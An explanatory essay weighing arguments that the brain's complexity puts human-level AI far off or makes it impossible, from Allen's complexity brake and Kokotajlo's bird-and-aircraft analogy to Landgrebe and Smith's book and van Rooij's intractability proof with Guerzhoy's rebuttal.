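Allen's complexity brake is less convincing as an argument against creating intelligence from scratch. AI Impacts points out that Allen gave too little evidence about the pace of AI research to judge whether it was too slow. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected that people can model systems they do not understand. He was thinking of brain scans, but language models are a better example, because developers train them without knowing in advance how the finished network will work.

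Researchers who look to the brain for ideas have the same disagreement. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) describes one side as arguing that the brain is needlessly complex, so engineers should imitate only high-level functions such as reasoning. The other side doubts that anyone could work out those functions by observing them, and compares the task to reverse-engineering a computer chip by watching it run five programs. Training a network avoids both problems, since developers don't have to copy the brain's cells or write down how it reasons. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), describes AI research as "discovering new routes to intelligence".

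Allen said that AI could not yet infer, for example, that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. A commenter in *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* suspected that by the time a machine could do this, human-level AI would not be far off. Leading chatbots now make such inferences easily, although neuroscientists still lack the deep understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought the software would require.

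### What has to fit in the genome

Kurzweil (2011) replied the following week in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen had apparently not read his book and had ignored its arguments. One is that the brain's design must fit in the genome. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil estimates that removing the repetition from the genome leaves only 30 to 100 million bytes, and concludes that the design is about a billion times simpler than the brain. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he gives a figure of 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word.

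He thinks the genome specifies processes that begin with random connections and then organise themselves, rather than listing the brain's connections. He also points out how repetitive the brain is. The cerebellum, for example, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times.

The biologist PZ Myers had attacked this argument a year earlier in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). He argues that the amount of information in a seed does not limit the complexity of the process it starts. In his analogy, counting the transistors in an Intel processor doesn't tell us how much information its software contains, and someone who builds a perfect imitation of the processor still doesn't have a video game to run on it. Myers adds that neurons of the same type look alike, but each one is unique, and the differences matter even though the genome doesn't specify them.

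Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, compare the genome to the narrow layer of an autoencoder, a type of neural network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. An autoencoder trained on pictures of horses squeezes each picture through this layer, which forces it to learn what horses have in common. The rest of the network, the decoder, can then turn the compressed version into a new picture of a horse. In this comparison, evolution does the compressing and the cells of the embryo do the rebuilding. But an embryo has to build its own decoder as it grows. It starts with a working cell as well as a genome, and it develops in a particular environment.

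Kurzweil and Myers are partly talking about different things. If we measure each item by the length of its shortest description, then roughly

adult brain ≤ genome + cell and its chemistry + chance + experience

Kurzweil's figures limit only the information in the genome, and Myers is right that the other items could be much larger, but they don't all matter equally for AI. Chance probably matters little, because people's brains differ in many accidental details and nearly all of those brains work. Training data can take the place of experience. The chemistry is harder to assess. In an embryo the reactions happen on their own, while a computer simulating them would have to calculate each one, but a machine that learns in some other way may not need to simulate them.

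### Recent versions

The argument has changed little since 2011. *Why Brains Beat AI*, a blog post from 2025, names three advantages of the brain: thousands of mechanisms that AI lacks, such as dendrites; plasticity, the ability of neurons to keep rewiring themselves; and an evolved ability to learn from other people. A summary that its author posted on a forum, *Why brains beat AI*, claims only that each of these "may be necessary for AGI", which justifies uncertainty but doesn't show that progress is likely to stall. Social learning is also an odd choice, since a model trained on human writing starts with much of what people have learned from one another over thousands of years.

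In February 2026 the commentator Aakash Gupta made a similar argument from a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain. The map took researchers ten years and came to 1.4 petabytes of data. Gupta said it should "mass-humble every AI lab on the planet", according to Business Today's *Explained*, and estimated that a map of the whole brain would take 1.4 zettabytes, or 1.4 million petabytes.

But the amount of data in a scan depends mainly on the microscope's resolution and the sample's size. A 300-gram pigeon has a volume of about 300,000 cubic millimetres, so scanning it in the same detail would produce about 0.4 zettabytes, yet engineers built aircraft without such a scan.

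### Birds and aircraft

*Why Brains Beat AI* responded to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had predicted that leading AI companies might set off a dangerous chain of events by 2027. Kokotajlo had already answered this kind of argument in January 2021 in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, which argues that the brain's complexity, efficiency and mystery are almost no evidence about how hard it will be to build AI powerful enough to transform society.

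He asks us to suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough. Would our brains look any different if this were true? He thinks they wouldn't, for five reasons:

- Evolved things are usually hard to understand, even when a simple design would work. Before aircraft existed, people watched buzzards glide for miles without flapping and could not explain it.
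- A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, restrict movement and make birth harder. Evolution does better to fit clever mechanisms into a small brain.
- A childhood ten times longer would give an animal far more chances to die before it reproduced, so evolution builds in instincts instead of relying on more experience.
- Evolution tests millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so it gets a huge search for improvements at no extra cost.
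- An intelligent animal with no instincts might not bother to reproduce. Much of the brain's complexity may be there to give us the right goals, not to make us clever.

Kokotajlo imagines a sceptic in the late 1800s listing the differences between birds and flying machines. Birds flap their wings, sense tiny currents of air and grow new feathers, and nobody knew how they steered without crashing. All of this was true, but aircraft flew without flapping or growing feathers, and their designers found another way to steer.

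Kokotajlo guessed that early flying machines had mainly lacked an engine powerful enough for its weight. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for engines of the period. Their power-to-weight ratio rose over time, and powered flight arrived at about the time it matched that of bird muscle. Kokotajlo thinks the Wright brothers' study of birds and wind tunnel experiments explain why they were first, but not why somebody succeeded in that decade. He suggests that size and training time may play the same role for AI that engine power played for flight.

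The data have gaps. The bird muscle figure comes from one species, and most of the steam engine figures use the weight of the whole locomotive. Kokotajlo didn't expect better data to change the overall picture.

He also argued that enough power can make up for a lack of insight. He wrote that even a crude craft with a rotor at each end and a low centre of gravity would fly if its engines were 100 times as powerful for their weight. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity would not have kept it stable. The mistake made him take somewhat more seriously the possibility that AI researchers are also missing important insights.

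Kokotajlo doesn't dismiss every argument from the brain. He thinks that a sound argument about some property of the brain has to show two things:

1. Advanced AI probably needs that property.

2. Researchers won't find a way to provide it fairly soon after they have enough size and training time.

### How much the brain's complexity should change our minds

Kokotajlo's point is easier to see as a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the same observation. One hypothesis is that human-level AI needs something as intricate as a brain. The other is that a large, simple design would be enough. The observation, E, is that the human brain is complex, efficient and poorly understood. Then

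odds after E = odds before E × P(E | intricacy needed) / P(E | simple design enough)

Suppose we start with even odds that AI needs the brain's intricacy. If intelligence does need an intricate brain, we would almost certainly find that ours is intricate, so we might give E a probability of 0.99. If Kokotajlo is right about evolution, we would probably find the same thing even if a simple design were enough, so we might give E a probability of 0.95 in that case. The ratio of the two is about 1.04, which raises the probability that AI needs the intricacy from 50% to 51%.

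Someone who thinks evolution would have found the simple design half the time would use 0.5 instead of 0.95. The ratio would be 1.98, and the probability would rise to 66%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a sceptic has to argue that evolution would probably have given us simpler brains if simpler brains could do the job. Another discovery about dendrites, or another petabyte of brain images, makes little difference unless we would be surprised to find it if a simple design were enough.

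### Limits of the comparison with flight

One objection is that evolution tends to remove features that use a lot of energy and do nothing. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so most of its complexity is probably useful for something. But that complexity could be useful to an animal without being necessary for a machine. A mechanism that lets one neuron do the work of ten saves space and energy inside a skull, but a data centre can use ten units instead.

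Flight is also only one case, and we know how it turned out. Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence and says he would like to see a study of other attempts to build something that nature had already produced. Some of those attempts would support his argument less well. For example, nobody has built a machine that can feed, repair and copy itself as a bacterium does.

The most serious problem with the comparison to flight is that "human-level" covers many abilities, while flight is closer to a single one. Airliners are faster than any bird and carry far more, but they can't land on a twig or catch insects. Someone in 1900 would have been right to predict that no machine would soon match everything a swallow does. Similarly, a simple design might greatly exceed people at some tasks and fail at others.

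*General Evolvable Brains*, from the economist Robin Hanson's blog, suggests that human brains may be so flexible because they contain an unusually large toolbox of mental modules that can combine in many ways. If so, intelligence may not depend on any single quantity as much as flight depended on engine power, and a machine might need a great many of these tools. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* takes the opposite view, that simple designs combined with general learning are a path to general intelligence and perhaps the only practical one. Training can produce at least some tools that nobody designed, such as the method Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to break lines, but it is still unknown whether training can produce all the important ones.

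### Dendrites and other details of cells

Kokotajlo's two conditions are easiest to apply to one property at a time. The strongest recent evidence about dendrites comes from researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who trained an artificial network to imitate 12 simulated human neurons and 12 simulated rat neurons, and gave higher scores to neurons that were harder to imitate. The human neurons averaged 0.38 and the rat neurons 0.22, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Human brain cells may be far more powerful computers than scientists thought*. Of 58 features of neuron shape, the total area of the dendrites best predicted the score. Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, calls human neurons sophisticated mini-computers.

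The study supports the premise that brains are complex, and it may help explain how people differ from rats. But it doesn't show that a machine needs dendrites, because a larger group of simple units can do what a dendrite does.

In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue that surprisingly few biological details affect the brain's algorithms, the steps it uses to solve problems. They distinguish details that constrain an algorithm from details that only help the brain run it. Similarly, a computer won't work unless its silicon is treated properly, but the treatment doesn't determine which programs it can run, whereas a small memory rules out programs that are too large to fit.

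Part of their evidence is that models made of simple units often reproduce how individual neurons behave, even though the models have no dendrites or glia (the cells that support neurons). Two simple constraints seem to explain a lot: a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. Under suitable conditions, a network with those constraints does best when each unit represents one variable, as many neurons in the brain do.

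Whittington and Dorrell tentatively place dendrites, glia and ion channels among the details that matter less. They say their thesis is a long way from substantiated. They focus mainly on areas such as the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex because researchers know less about the algorithms behind vision.

If AI does need everything a neuron does, it could need about 250 times as many parameters as Kimi K3 has, assuming it takes 8,000 parameters to replace each of the brain's neurons. Kimi K3 has ten times as many parameters as Gopher had in late 2021. If growth continued at that rate, a 250-fold increase would take about 11 years. A sceptic could reasonably call that far off, but would first have to show that AI needs the extra complexity.

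### Inborn structure

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador makes a stronger case for a different property, innate wiring, in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). He argues that animals depend less on clever learning than AI researchers tend to assume, because evolution has already wired their brains to do certain things or to learn them quickly. A foal can walk within hours of birth, for example, and a spider can hunt without being taught. The genome can't list every connection, so it has to compress this wiring into rules. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suggests that AI researchers could learn from the wiring it produces.

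A foal that took a year to learn to walk would not survive, so it needs inborn structure. A model can train for months before anyone relies on it, so it may be able to learn from data what an animal inherits. It would need built-in structure only where there is too little data to learn from, so the question is largely about sample efficiency. Kokotajlo considered sample efficiency one of the better candidates for a sound argument against early transformative AI, although he was not convinced by it.

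Kurzweil's argument is more useful here than it was against Myers. If the inborn structure fits in the genome, the instructions that AI lacks cannot be enormously long, at least for a system that can do the work of a developing cell. But short instructions can still be very hard to find, just as eight random letters are hard to recover from their hash. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to search. Engineers can search more intelligently and can train a network to pick up some of the same structure from data, but nobody knows how long finding the rest would take.

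### Energy and a body

A machine does not need to match the brain's energy efficiency to match its abilities, just as aircraft can fly despite using energy less efficiently than birds. *Creating Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the megawatts that computer clusters need to run language models, and counts energy efficiency among the traits that evolution has optimised and AI lacks. A one-megawatt cluster uses 50,000 times the power of a brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs $100 an hour, compared with a fifth of a cent for 20 watts. But if the cluster serves 10,000 people at once, the electricity costs only a cent an hour per person. Efficiency does affect how many copies of a system people can afford to run.

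Claims about the body often concern feeling or consciousness rather than ability. Stewart (2025), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues that a central nervous system can only be grown, not manufactured or simulated, and that without one a machine cannot feel pain or love. He concludes that AI will never be fit to lead, but accepts that it may exceed people "on almost every measure". The philosopher Dorothea Olkowski argues in *The brain is not a computer* that the brain's signals are too chemically complex, and too bound up with the whole body, for binary logic to capture. Her main subject is consciousness. As an argument about ability, this does not account for computers already using binary numbers to approximate chemical reactions and the weather.

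A machine needs a body to do housework, but that body doesn't have to be biological, and a language model can control one through the same kind of commands it uses for other tools. It is harder to say whether a system needs years of physical experience to develop ordinary common sense. Evidence from blind people and text-only models suggests that language can replace some of that experience, but it doesn't show how much.

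### What simple designs have achieved

The models of 2026 are the best test so far of whether a machine needs the brain's complexity. A transformer consists of simple units, with no dendrites or body chemistry. Yet systems built from transformers have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, finished software tasks that take a person about a week, and worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. Because these systems did those things, none of the achievements can require a property that the systems lack.

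Continuing the earlier example, suppose such systems had a 50% chance of getting this far by 2026 if a simple design is enough for human-level AI, and a 10% chance if it isn't. With these numbers, which are also invented, the probability that AI needs the intricacy of a brain would fall from 51% to 17%. The achievements should change our minds much more than the brain's complexity does, because their probability depends on which hypothesis is true.

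A sceptic could reply that only the design is simple. The finished network has trillions of parameters, and nobody can fully explain what it computes, so perhaps intelligence depends on complexity after all. That may well be true, but training can produce a great deal of the necessary complexity from a short program and a lot of data, so the sceptic can no longer claim that nobody knows how to produce it.

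Much of that data came from human brains, whereas aircraft did not learn to fly from recordings of birds. The success of language models therefore doesn't show that a simple design could have reached this level without human writing. This matters for understanding intelligence, but less for predicting when human-level AI will arrive, since the writing already exists.

The results are also weak evidence about abilities the models have not yet shown, such as learning a job over many months or running a household. Someone who always thought machines would need inborn structure for physical skills but not for mathematics would have expected the proofs anyway and has no reason to change their mind. To defend this view, they would still have to explain why more data, larger networks or practice in simulation could not replace that structure.

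## Two claimed proofs that human-level AI cannot be built

Most arguments from the brain's complexity, including Paul Allen's complexity brake, conclude only that human-level AI is a long way off. Two others are meant to prove that nobody will build it: a philosophical argument about complex systems and a theorem about learning from data. If either is sound, both the narrow and broad claims are false.

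### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They say that no machine will ever have even the general intelligence of a crow. Slightly shortened, their argument runs:

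1. A machine with general intelligence would need an intelligence at least comparable to a human's.

2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (roughly, the brain and central nervous system) in software.

3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.

4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.

5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.

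Conclusion: artificial general intelligence is impossible.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as simple machines, whose behaviour people can predict from equations and rules. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, goes through the seven features they list, all of which living things have:

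- Its make-up changes. Parts come and go, and new kinds of part can appear.
- Its parts do different jobs. Mass and velocity are enough to describe how the bodies in a Newtonian system interact, but each kind of protein in a cell has its own role, which can change.
- Several of the basic forces of physics act in it at once.
- It is non-ergodic, which means that averages over its possible states do not tell us what it will do.
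- It is driven. An energy supply, such as food, keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
- It depends on its context, and the boundary between it and its surroundings keeps shifting.
- It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can lead to large differences later.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, put most of the weight on non-ergodicity. They borrow an example from economics, in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability:

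average over many players: (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 per round

typical result for one player: √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95 per round

If a vast number of people each start with $100 and play 100 rounds, their average wealth rises to about $13,000, because a few of them win enormous sums. The typical player ends up with about 50 cents.

Machine learning relies on averages too. Training lowers a model's average loss on past data, which guarantees good results on new data only if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing in ways that no past sample can capture, so the guarantee never holds.

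Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantee, but an AI system can work well without one. People also learn from a past that differs from the future. Non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a system impossible to model, since anyone who knows the rules of the gamble can calculate the chance of every outcome. Landgrebe and Smith accept that real complex systems are much harder to model than this example, so their case depends on the claim that nobody can find good enough rules for those systems.

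### Coping with a complex world

Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, finds two arguments in Landgrebe and Smith's work. One is about emulating the brain, as in the steps above. The other is about how people cope with the world around them:

1. Computers cannot model some complex systems, such as the weather and the stock market, well enough.

2. People cope with such systems.

3. If the brain were a computer, people could cope with them only by modelling them well enough.

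Conclusion: the brain is not a computer.

Simon objects that the argument uses "cope" in two senses. If it means doing as well as someone with an accurate model, people don't cope. Nobody can tell whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so a traveller packs both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the market. If coping only means getting by with rules of thumb, computers can use them too.

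Landgrebe and Smith agreed that this argument was flawed, but replied that it was Simon's and that they had not made it in the book. However, they make a similar argument in their 2026 article, where they say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation" and that this is what intelligence is. The same question arises about "adequately". People are also prepared, by years of experience and by brains that evolution has shaped.

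### Copying one brain or building another mind

Simon replies to the emulation argument that copying a particular system is different from producing another system of the same kind. Forecasters usually can't say more than a few hours ahead exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can build a computer model of a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, a program might be unable to predict what a particular person will decide tomorrow and still be as intelligent as a person. The difficulty of copying an individual matters to people who hope to upload their minds, but building general intelligence doesn't require such a copy.

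He adds that artificial networks are also hard to copy. If someone reconstructs a network without knowing its exact parameters, a slightly stronger connection could change one decision, and the copy's later behaviour could diverge widely from the original's. The difficulty of predicting a brain's behaviour in detail therefore does not show that brains do something computers can't.

Even a machine of the right general kind might differ from people in ways that matter. Simon compares this to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine and sampler that cannot reproduce a human drummer's fine timing but that people still use to make music. Someone who thinks a machine's differences from a brain rule out intelligence has to explain why those differences matter.

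Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, draws a related distinction between simulation and emulation. One system simulates another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, by any method. It emulates the other if it also works in the same way, for instance by following the same algorithm. If one person works out 17 × 6 by adding 17 six times, and another adds 10 × 6 and 7 × 6, each simulates the other's multiplication but doesn't emulate it, because their methods differ.

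Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, argues that most AI researchers need only simulation. They don't have to reproduce any particular person, because human intelligence varies and a machine only has to fall within the human range. A simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet, but Rapaport argues that an imitation of something made of information can be the real thing. For example, a simulated calculator gives real answers.

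He also thinks Landgrebe and Smith set the standard too high. They say self-driving cars need the reliability that mathematical proof provides, but human drivers have accidents. A car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough.

Landgrebe and Smith deny that they required a perfect emulation. They reply that nobody knows how to imitate even a parrot's intelligence, at any level of exactness. This avoids Rapaport's objection about perfection, but it makes the argument depend more on steps 2 and 3, which say that engineers must emulate the brain and need a predictive model to do so.

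The argument depends on those steps, and they look weak. Evolution produced brains without modelling anything. Rapaport points out that people build steam engines and computers without being able to analyse them completely. In *Your Book Review* (2023), on Astral Codex Ten, an anonymous reader raises a similar objection to *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, observing that people build things they don't understand all the time. The reader suggests that the book's arguments show that it is difficult to guarantee an AI is safe, not that building one is impossible.

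Language models are the clearest case, because developers train them without a predictive model of the brain or of the finished network. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the trained network is itself a mathematical model, and an inadequate one. But researchers would then have to test whether it is adequate, because no general theorem about complex systems has settled the question.

### Unknown mathematics

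Landgrebe and Smith compare building general intelligence to building a perpetual motion machine. They also say that they mainly mean "impossible" in the sense of the halting problem, which is the problem of writing a program that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing's work in 1936 led to a proof that no such program can exist. If one did, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, then does the opposite. The prediction would be wrong, so the first program cannot work for every case.

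Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of this kind. He separates two statements that they tend to run together:

- Nobody currently knows a mathematical method that can model complex systems well enough.
- There cannot be such a method.

Their survey of existing methods supports only the weaker statement. For the stronger one, they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say concluded that the necessary advance would never come. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) quotes Smith as saying that it would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. He compares the argument to concluding that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough.

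The two sides also disagree about a standard textbook on complex systems by Stefan Thurner and colleagues, which Landgrebe and Smith cite in support. Rapaport notes that the textbook rejects the idea that complex systems are incomprehensible and calls them "algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith answer that "algorithmic" here refers to processes in nature, not programs that anyone could write. Even if they have read the textbook correctly, it doesn't supply the missing proof.

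### The second edition and the 2026 article

In the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep the core argument, apply it to language models, and add a chapter on the limits of physics. They also discuss practical intelligence, which is knowing how to do something rather than knowing facts about it. They still hold that AI systems are pieces of mathematics that cannot think.

Language models are awkward for Landgrebe and Smith because the first edition of their book tied its case closely to language. Rapaport reports that it calls mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. It also says that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately to any conversation. Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that chatbots haven't mastered language because they still respond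 badly in some conversations, but people sometimes respond badly too.

The 2026 article answers two theoretical objections. One relies on the universal approximation theorem, under which a large enough neural network can match any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can produce it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will find that network. They add that it assumes a fixed function, while they think the relation between situations and good responses keeps changing. They are right that the theorem doesn't show that anyone can build general intelligence.

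The other objection is that the brain is a physical system, and that a sufficiently powerful computer could simulate any finite physical system, as the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. Landgrebe and Smith call Deutsch's idea a conjecture, and point out that a simulation would need the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. This is a good argument against copying a brain particle by particle. But they say they are claiming only that people cannot obtain the necessary models in practice, not that a complex system's behaviour would be uncomputable if people knew its equations and starting state.

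That is a large concession for a claim of mathematical impossibility, because it means that a program with human-level intelligence might exist and that a computer could run it. The remaining claim is that no search, including the training of a neural network, will ever find such a program. The halting problem is different because no program that solves it exists.

Landgrebe and Smith also attack the evidence from benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix real software problems. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some leading models could also reproduce the reference solutions from memory. Memorised solutions inflate models' scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which lowers them.

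Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that faulty benchmarks don't prove their thesis, but they predict that tests with new material will show that models cannot cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training data. Taken literally, this prediction is already false, since models routinely handle sentences that nobody has written before. Claude Fable 5.2 also worked out most of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 cannot have been in Claude's training data.

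Those successes do not refute the whole thesis. Landgrebe and Smith have always accepted that AI can do extremely well where the rules are fixed, as they are in games and proofs. Running a household or a new company for a year would be a better test of their thesis. A machine that did such things as well as people would prove them wrong, but the failure of machines so far can't show that every future machine will fail.

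### Learning human behaviour from examples

The other claimed proof centres on a precise theorem. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist. But they argue that finding one by machine learning would take an impossible amount of time or data.

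They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program that fits in her computer's memory and, with a reasonable chance of success, satisfies

P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, written as a string of n zeros and ones, and A(s) is the program's response to it.
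- B is the set of all possible responses, and B_s contains those a person might give in situation s.
- |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a random response would be human-like.
- ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. It can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

If there are 1,000 possible responses and people might give any of 10 of them, a random response is human-like 1% of the time. A program that gave human-like responses 2% of the time would pass, provided its advantage over chance stayed large enough as situations became longer. Van Rooij and colleagues set this very low standard so that their result would also apply to the harder task of building a convincing human-like AI.

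They prove that the problem is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as n³. The steps for an intractable problem might grow like 2ⁿ instead. For n = 100,

n³ = 1 million steps

2ⁿ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps

At a billion steps per second, the first calculation takes a thousandth of a second and the second about 40 trillion years. More precisely, van Rooij and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast way to solve it would also provide a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

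### How the proof runs

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that each consist of a string of zeros and ones and a label, which is either 0 or 1. They know that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program can predict every label correctly, or no short program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. They have to work out which. The two cases could hardly be more different, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

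1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.

2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each label as the behaviour.

3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat the whole process several times and keep the best program.

4. If that program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If not, no short program can beat chance.

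5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible.

Conclusion: Dr. Ingenia cannot have a fast method.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like until someone tests it carefully. They apply this conclusion to major abilities such as language and reasoning as well as to the whole mind. They also argue that engineers could not get round the theorem by building the abilities separately, because a feasible way to build and combine the parts would be a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

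### Guerzhoy's objection

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) finds the mistake in step 2. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to learn human behaviour, but the proof gives it examples that could have come from almost any source. A method might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on those examples. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern of this general kind, which computer scientists already knew.

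Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, points out that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that computers can already do. Every step still holds if we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs". It would follow that no computer can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition, but neural networks have classified them successfully since 2012. The reasoning would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

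A problem can be intractable in general but easy in the cases that matter. Finding the shortest route through a set of towns, for example, is NP-hard, but trivial if the towns lie along one straight road. Human behaviour is also highly structured. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people who write English mostly follow its grammar.

Van Rooij and colleagues allow only sources of examples that a computer could sample quickly, a restriction Iris van Rooij has stressed. Guerzhoy notes this response but replies that the restriction still allows many sources that look nothing like human behaviour, including the hash functions that scramble text beyond recovery. Nobody has shown that learning to behave like a person is as hard as learning to reverse a hash.

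The same gap undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia's task is easier than the real one. Perfect data and a low standard do make it easier, but the proof also makes it harder by requiring her method to work on examples unrelated to people, which no real developer has to do.

### What a repaired proof would need

The theorem therefore bears on AI only if human behaviour is about as hard to learn as the worst cases the proof allows. To show this, someone would first have to describe human behaviour mathematically, which nobody has done.

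Another possible repair is to find some part of human behaviour that is impossible to learn. People can follow algorithms with pen and paper, so perhaps their behaviour includes the outputs of functions that are as hard to learn as a hash. Guerzhoy doubts that this would help. If the examples include the person's written working, the task may become much easier. If they leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, the task becomes impossible for the uninteresting reason that another person couldn't do it either.

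A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design suited to images. Similarly, a method suited to human behaviour could succeed even though no method works on everything. Children seem to have such a method. They learn to behave like people partly by observing people, with the help of whatever evolution has built in, though they would presumably do no better than a computer at reversing hashes.

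Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail even their low standard, which is hard to believe for conversation. A message of 1,000 words is roughly 50,000 bits long. A random string of letters of that length would almost never be a sensible reply, and a chatbot's replies are sensible far more often. When van Rooij and colleagues cite careful tests that reveal differences between AI systems and people, they use a much higher standard than the one in their theorem.

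Strictly speaking, the success of chatbots can't refute the theorem, because the theorem describes how the difficulty grows as situations become longer without limit, which is compatible with success at any particular length. For the same reason, we can't infer from the theorem whether the difficulty will be a serious obstacle at the lengths that matter in human life.
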